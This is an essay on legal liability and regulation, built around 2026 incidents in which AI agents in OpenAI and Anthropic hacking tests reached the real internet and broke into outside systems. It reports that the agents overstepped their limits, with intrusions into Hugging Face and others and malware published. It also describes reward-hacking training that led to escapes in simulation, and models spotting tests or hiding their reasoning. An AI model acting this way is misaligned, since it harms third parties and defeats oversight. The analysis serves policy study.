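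While looking for answers there, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also got into an application hosted by another company, Modal, and used accounts on several other services. An unreleased research model did most of this. The intrusions did not raise its score. Most agents already had the hidden answer but carried on because they wrongly expected the grading software to check how they had found it.

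Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems belonging to three organizations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. The models' task was to find hidden information in a fictional network, and their instructions stated that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

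In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

Both companies admitted mistakes. OpenAI had not run its usual monitoring on these tests, and one of its teams had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for recklessness and for explaining away signs that the systems were real.

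### What each test would have said the day before

The table applies each legal test to what the companies knew, or could have found out, by the day before the intrusions began. Agents in the OpenAI tests first entered an outside system on July 9, so the cutoff for OpenAI is July 8. For Anthropic's earliest incidents, the cutoff is a day in April, before OpenAI had disclosed anything.

| Test | Answer on the day before | Clear or a guess? |
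|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care, OpenAI | It should have expected another escape, and it had monitoring that it did not use | Fairly clear |
| Reasonable care, Anthropic | Someone should have checked the internet connection | Fairly clear, but who should have done it is a guess |
| ALARP | Neither company could have shown that the missing checks cost too much | Fairly clear |
| Numerical limits | Nobody had a failure rate to compare with a limit | Clear |
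| Consumer expectations | People don't expect a model under test to attack strangers, but the victims had not bought it | A guess |
| Risk-utility | A sealed and monitored test was a safer alternative | Clear, if the model counts as a product |
| EU product liability | The known victims were mainly organizations, which cannot claim | Clear |
| Careful human | A careful security tester attacks only the agreed targets | Clear, but hard to check in advance |
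| EU AI Act and its code | The duties may not cover a model that never goes on sale | A guess |

#### Foreseeability and the missing precaution

OpenAI had several warnings, starting with the first signs in May. On July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team opened an investigation the next day, blocked one route the agents could use and later rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, but courts generally treat what employees learn at work as known to the company. Negligence law requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, so it does not matter that nobody could have guessed Hugging Face would be the victim. Agents that had reached the internet once could plausibly do it again.

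Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reports that on July 20 OpenAI had described a separate escape, in which a pre-release model posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. This escape strengthens the case for foreseeability only if staff knew about it before July 9.

The obvious missing precaution was monitoring. OpenAI found that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the July version might have done worse. Monitoring would not have interfered with the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the models could do without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI later found that those safeguards could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely, but using them would have defeated that purpose.

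OpenAI has not given figures for the cost of the monitoring or for Hugging Face's losses, so nobody outside the company can calculate the Hand formula. But OpenAI already had the monitoring software, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, a delay that probably cost it more than monitoring a few tests would have.

The precaution missing in Anthropic's case, checking whether the test machines were offline, would have taken even less effort. As in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, there was no good reason to neglect even a small risk. It is less certain whether the check was Anthropic's job or Irregular's, and whether anyone in April should have expected a model to attack a real company by mistake. Since July, the excuse that such an attack was unforeseeable has been much weaker. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients that the two disclosures made the risk "no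 longer hypothetical".

Even if both companies were careless, the victims might recover little. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and no injuries or physical damage appear in the published accounts.

#### Good practice

An inspector had little official guidance to apply. As late as September 2026, a bill in Congress proposed giving NIST, the American standards agency, a year to write standards for AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic wrote its own rules for outside testers only after the incidents. The rules require testers to keep the model offline by default, check this before every test, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor it live. Government testing had problems too. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had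 taken unauthorized actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Yet both companies were already taking similar precautions elsewhere. OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents, and Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in April, though it later admitted that the drive did not cover evaluations. Similarly, the National Coal Board had supports in more than half of its roads but not in the one that collapsed. ALARP protects people's health and safety, not their data, so it applies here only by analogy. But a company that had never considered a cheap precaution could hardly prove that the cost of taking it was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

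A numerical limit would have been no help. Intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including at least one intrusion, and Anthropic would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. Four of the six came from a single exercise, so the rate depends heavily on which exercises a tester chooses.

#### Victims who were not customers

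Product liability fits the intrusions badly. The American rules apply to sellers, and OpenAI never intended to sell the research model. Anthropic supplies some of the models involved to customers. Its generally available models come with safeguards that were off in the tests, but some partners can use Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. If a court treated these models as products, it could still protect bystanders, and jurors would not need an expert to tell them that a model being tested should stay inside the test environment. The victims' expectations are harder to use, because most had probably never thought about Anthropic's or OpenAI's tests.

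The alternative design is the same model in a properly sealed environment, with monitoring. It is easy to name, which is unusual for AI, but it would make the test safer to run without making the model itself safer. A claimant who had to propose different training would find that much harder.

Comparing agents with humans is more useful here than for most AI abilities, because companies already hire people to break into their systems and agree on the targets with them beforehand. Anthropic says that a human going to the lengths one model did would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise. One OpenAI agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while a few others refused to take part. To discover such behavior beforehand, a company would have needed a safe test that looked real to the model.

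The EU's code of practice covers both cyberattacks and loss of control, but it focuses on models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model kept for research. Capability thresholds have a related gap. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model needed safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. The company had to run the hacking test that caused the damage in order to measure the model's capabilities.

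### The Senate proposal

American hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a federal appeals court said in August 2026 that this law treats an AI agent as a tool, not a person. Techdirt considers charges over the July incidents unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may give no clear answer.

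Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to change this, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives the main terms of the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards when they knew or should have known that their agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

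OpenAI and Anthropic knew that their models might be able to hack, since they were testing for it. A case against them under the bill would therefore depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. Courts already decide this question in negligence cases, but the bill adds a possible prison sentence. Hawley had called OpenAI's test and its reported failure to act on what it discovered "reckless", according to IAPP, but a court would have to decide that without a stated level of acceptable risk. The bill could also make companies wary of running such tests. The words "should have known" reduce this danger, because a developer could not escape liability just by not testing.

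At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm said that proving intent could be a problem in criminal cases, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he also thought existing state tort law could adapt. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to show which precaution OpenAI had missed. A House bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether current law covers rogue agents.

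### When an agent leaves its assigned use

General-purpose AI is usually hard to assess because it has no fixed use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and what tools they connect to it. Most organizations do not list possible misuses systematically.

Each of the July agents did have a fixed use, a hacking exercise on an isolated machine, but went beyond that use. One OpenAI agent wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task. A careful assessor would have found little danger in the assigned use, since every target was supposed to be part of the exercise.

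The best reply is to assess what a system can reach as well as what it is for. An agent that cannot send anything out of a locked machine cannot break into a hospital's computers, whatever its task. This approach works well for testing and some business uses, but poorly for a chatbot, whose advice can be dangerous even if the software never accesses another computer.

### Evidence that goes out of date

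Legal tests that weigh probabilities assume that last year's evidence is relevant to this year's product. METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year. An estimate of how often a model causes harm can therefore become obsolete while a regulator is still reviewing it.

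The probability can change within one model, too. OpenAI saw attempts to probe the limits of the test environment become more common during a single training run. The incident also came mainly from agents set to use an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, so two tests of the same model at different settings could give very different results.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The model did not misbehave as much before this training. These simulations can't give a real-world accident rate, but they suggest that the rate also depends partly on training defects that outsiders never see.

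Models may also recognize that they are being tested, and one that behaved well only during tests would look safer than it was. In the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 instead mistook the real internet for a simulation. It noted that publishing its malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published it. An older model continued after recognizing that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. A test in an obvious simulation mainly measures what a model does when it believes the situation isn't real.

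Continued monitoring partly addresses this objection. Regulators could treat a test before release as a first estimate and require the developer to update it with evidence from real use. In both companies' tests, investigators could read the models' written reasoning, including their doubts about whether an attack was allowed. But this reasoning may become less reliable as evidence if models learn to hide what they are thinking. Anthropic tries to avoid training on written reasoning for this reason, but found that some of its training runs had accidentally done so.

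### Harm through other people's choices

Several other people's choices contributed to the July intrusions, although no criminal was behind them. Someone had left Hugging Face passwords or keys exposed on the internet. Some of the organizations that Claude entered had weak passwords, and one security company's scanner had run the malicious software automatically. A court could divide responsibility among these parties, as Hand did with the barge owner, but nobody could have calculated in advance how their mistakes would combine.

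Deliberate misuse is harder still to predict, because attackers choose what to do after seeing the safeguards. 葉 reports that Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the Senate hearing about a case in which an AI model had guided attackers into a water facility's control network. To predict such misuse, the model's developer would need to know how many people might try it, how skilled they were, and how well water companies protect themselves, which are all facts about the world outside the model.

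But the law already requires people to guard against some foreseeable crimes. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker, but one that publishes its model for download cannot, so it has to take most of its precautions before deciding to publish.

### Very small chances of very large losses

For the worst imaginable accidents, the loss in the Hand formula is so large that the result depends almost entirely on a probability nobody knows.

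Suppose a precaution would cost $1 billion and slightly reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, not counting anyone not yet born.

| Reduction in the probability | Expected loss avoided | Hand formula | ALARP, with a disproportion factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | Take the precaution | Take the precaution |
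| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | Leave it out | Take the precaution |
| 1 in a billion | $80 million | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| 1 in a trillion | $80,000 | Leave it out | Leave it out |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these rows. The usual methods for estimating the risk of rare accidents need failure rates for the parts, and few of those rates stay the same for long in AI. A developer, or someone who wanted to ban the technology, could therefore justify almost any decision by choosing the row that suited it.

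Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to adopt more methods from older safety industries. One of these, ALARP, may seem to ease this problem, because inspectors who apply it usually start with good practice and ask what else the company could do, so they often need no figure for the worst accident. That would have been enough in OpenAI's case, since the company had a monitoring system and no good reason to leave it off, whether the worst outcome was a stolen dataset or something far more serious.

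ALARP helps much less with expensive precautions, such as postponing a model for a year. To reject one, the company must show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, which depends on the unknown probability. Using a disproportion factor of 10 changes the answer in only one row of the table. If the possible loss is unlimited, ALARP fails because any reduction in the probability would justify any finite cost. The company could never stop adding precautions and would eventually have to stop building the system.

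A better approach is to track smaller failures that could lead to a disaster. Nobody can observe how often AI causes extinction, but companies can measure how often an agent gets out of a test environment, how often monitors miss it, and how long staff take to respond. Those numbers would also be unstable, but a rise would be a reason to act even without agreement on the chance of the worst outcome. This approach would not help with a disaster that came without smaller failures first.

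### Four possible repairs

#### Approving uses instead of models

A regulator could approve a model only for specific uses, such as reading a certain kind of scan or reviewing a company's code. This would restore the known users, known setting and known harm to count that most legal tests need. It would also make a traditional safety case easier to write.

Approving specific uses would work best where someone already controls the setting, such as a hospital. An ordinary chatbot has too many uses to approve one by one, and its users would not keep to a list. The July agents showed that the model might not keep to it either. An approval would therefore need to specify what the system can access, who can stop it, and how the operator will notice if the system goes beyond the approved use.

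#### Outright limits on some abilities

A regulator can ban something without estimating the unknown probability of a disaster. Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. HSE's upper limit on risk has a similar purpose, since it stops an activity whatever its benefits.

But a ban needs a test for the forbidden ability, and testing a model for hacking can be dangerous. Many abilities also have good uses. OpenAI argues that defenders need models that can find weaknesses before attackers do, and Hugging Face used AI models to investigate the July attack. A ban on all hacking ability would take these tools away from defenders, while criminals could keep using models they had already downloaded. Limits make more sense for abilities that few people legitimately need, or for combinations such as strong hacking ability with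 unrestricted internet access.

#### Putting the burden of proof on developers

The July incidents support this repair. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had full records of what their agents had done, and some victims did not know that anyone had entered their systems. A claimant or regulator who had to prove the case without those records would usually lose.

Representative Ro Khanna has called for certification of new models. A certification rule could require the developer to show that a model's risk is acceptable before releasing it. The probabilities would still be unknown, but the developer would lose if the evidence were too weak. In the Benzene case, the burden was on OSHA, which lost because it could not prove a significant risk. With the burden on the developer, a company that could not tell a risk of one in a million from one in a trillion would have to wait or add safeguards.

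The rule must still require something a developer can prove, such as that independent testers failed to get past a safeguard, that a monitor was running, or that a further precaution would cost far more than it achieved. The developer also needs a skeptical outsider to check its evidence. OpenAI brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research after its incident, but a licensing rule could require such a review beforehand.

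#### Approvals that expire

An approval could last only until the model changes, which suits AI better than a permanent license. "Change" would have to mean more than a new model name, because new tools, weaker safeguards, much longer reasoning or an unexpected incident can all change the risk. The approval would also need a fixed expiry date, because attackers can find new uses for an unchanged model.

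Frequent renewals would be expensive, and a regulator as slow as OSHA could not keep up. Developers might also put off a safety repair if it meant losing their approval. The rule should therefore let them make urgent repairs and submit the evidence afterward. Routine renewals could rely mostly on automated tests, with a full review for larger changes.

Such a rule might have made a difference at OpenAI, whose timeline shows that its tests resumed within days of the July 4 outage, before the leaders handling the incident understood that agents had been communicating. If the outage had automatically suspended permission to run the tests, someone would have had to explain what the agents had been doing and why they would not do it again before the tests could restart. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
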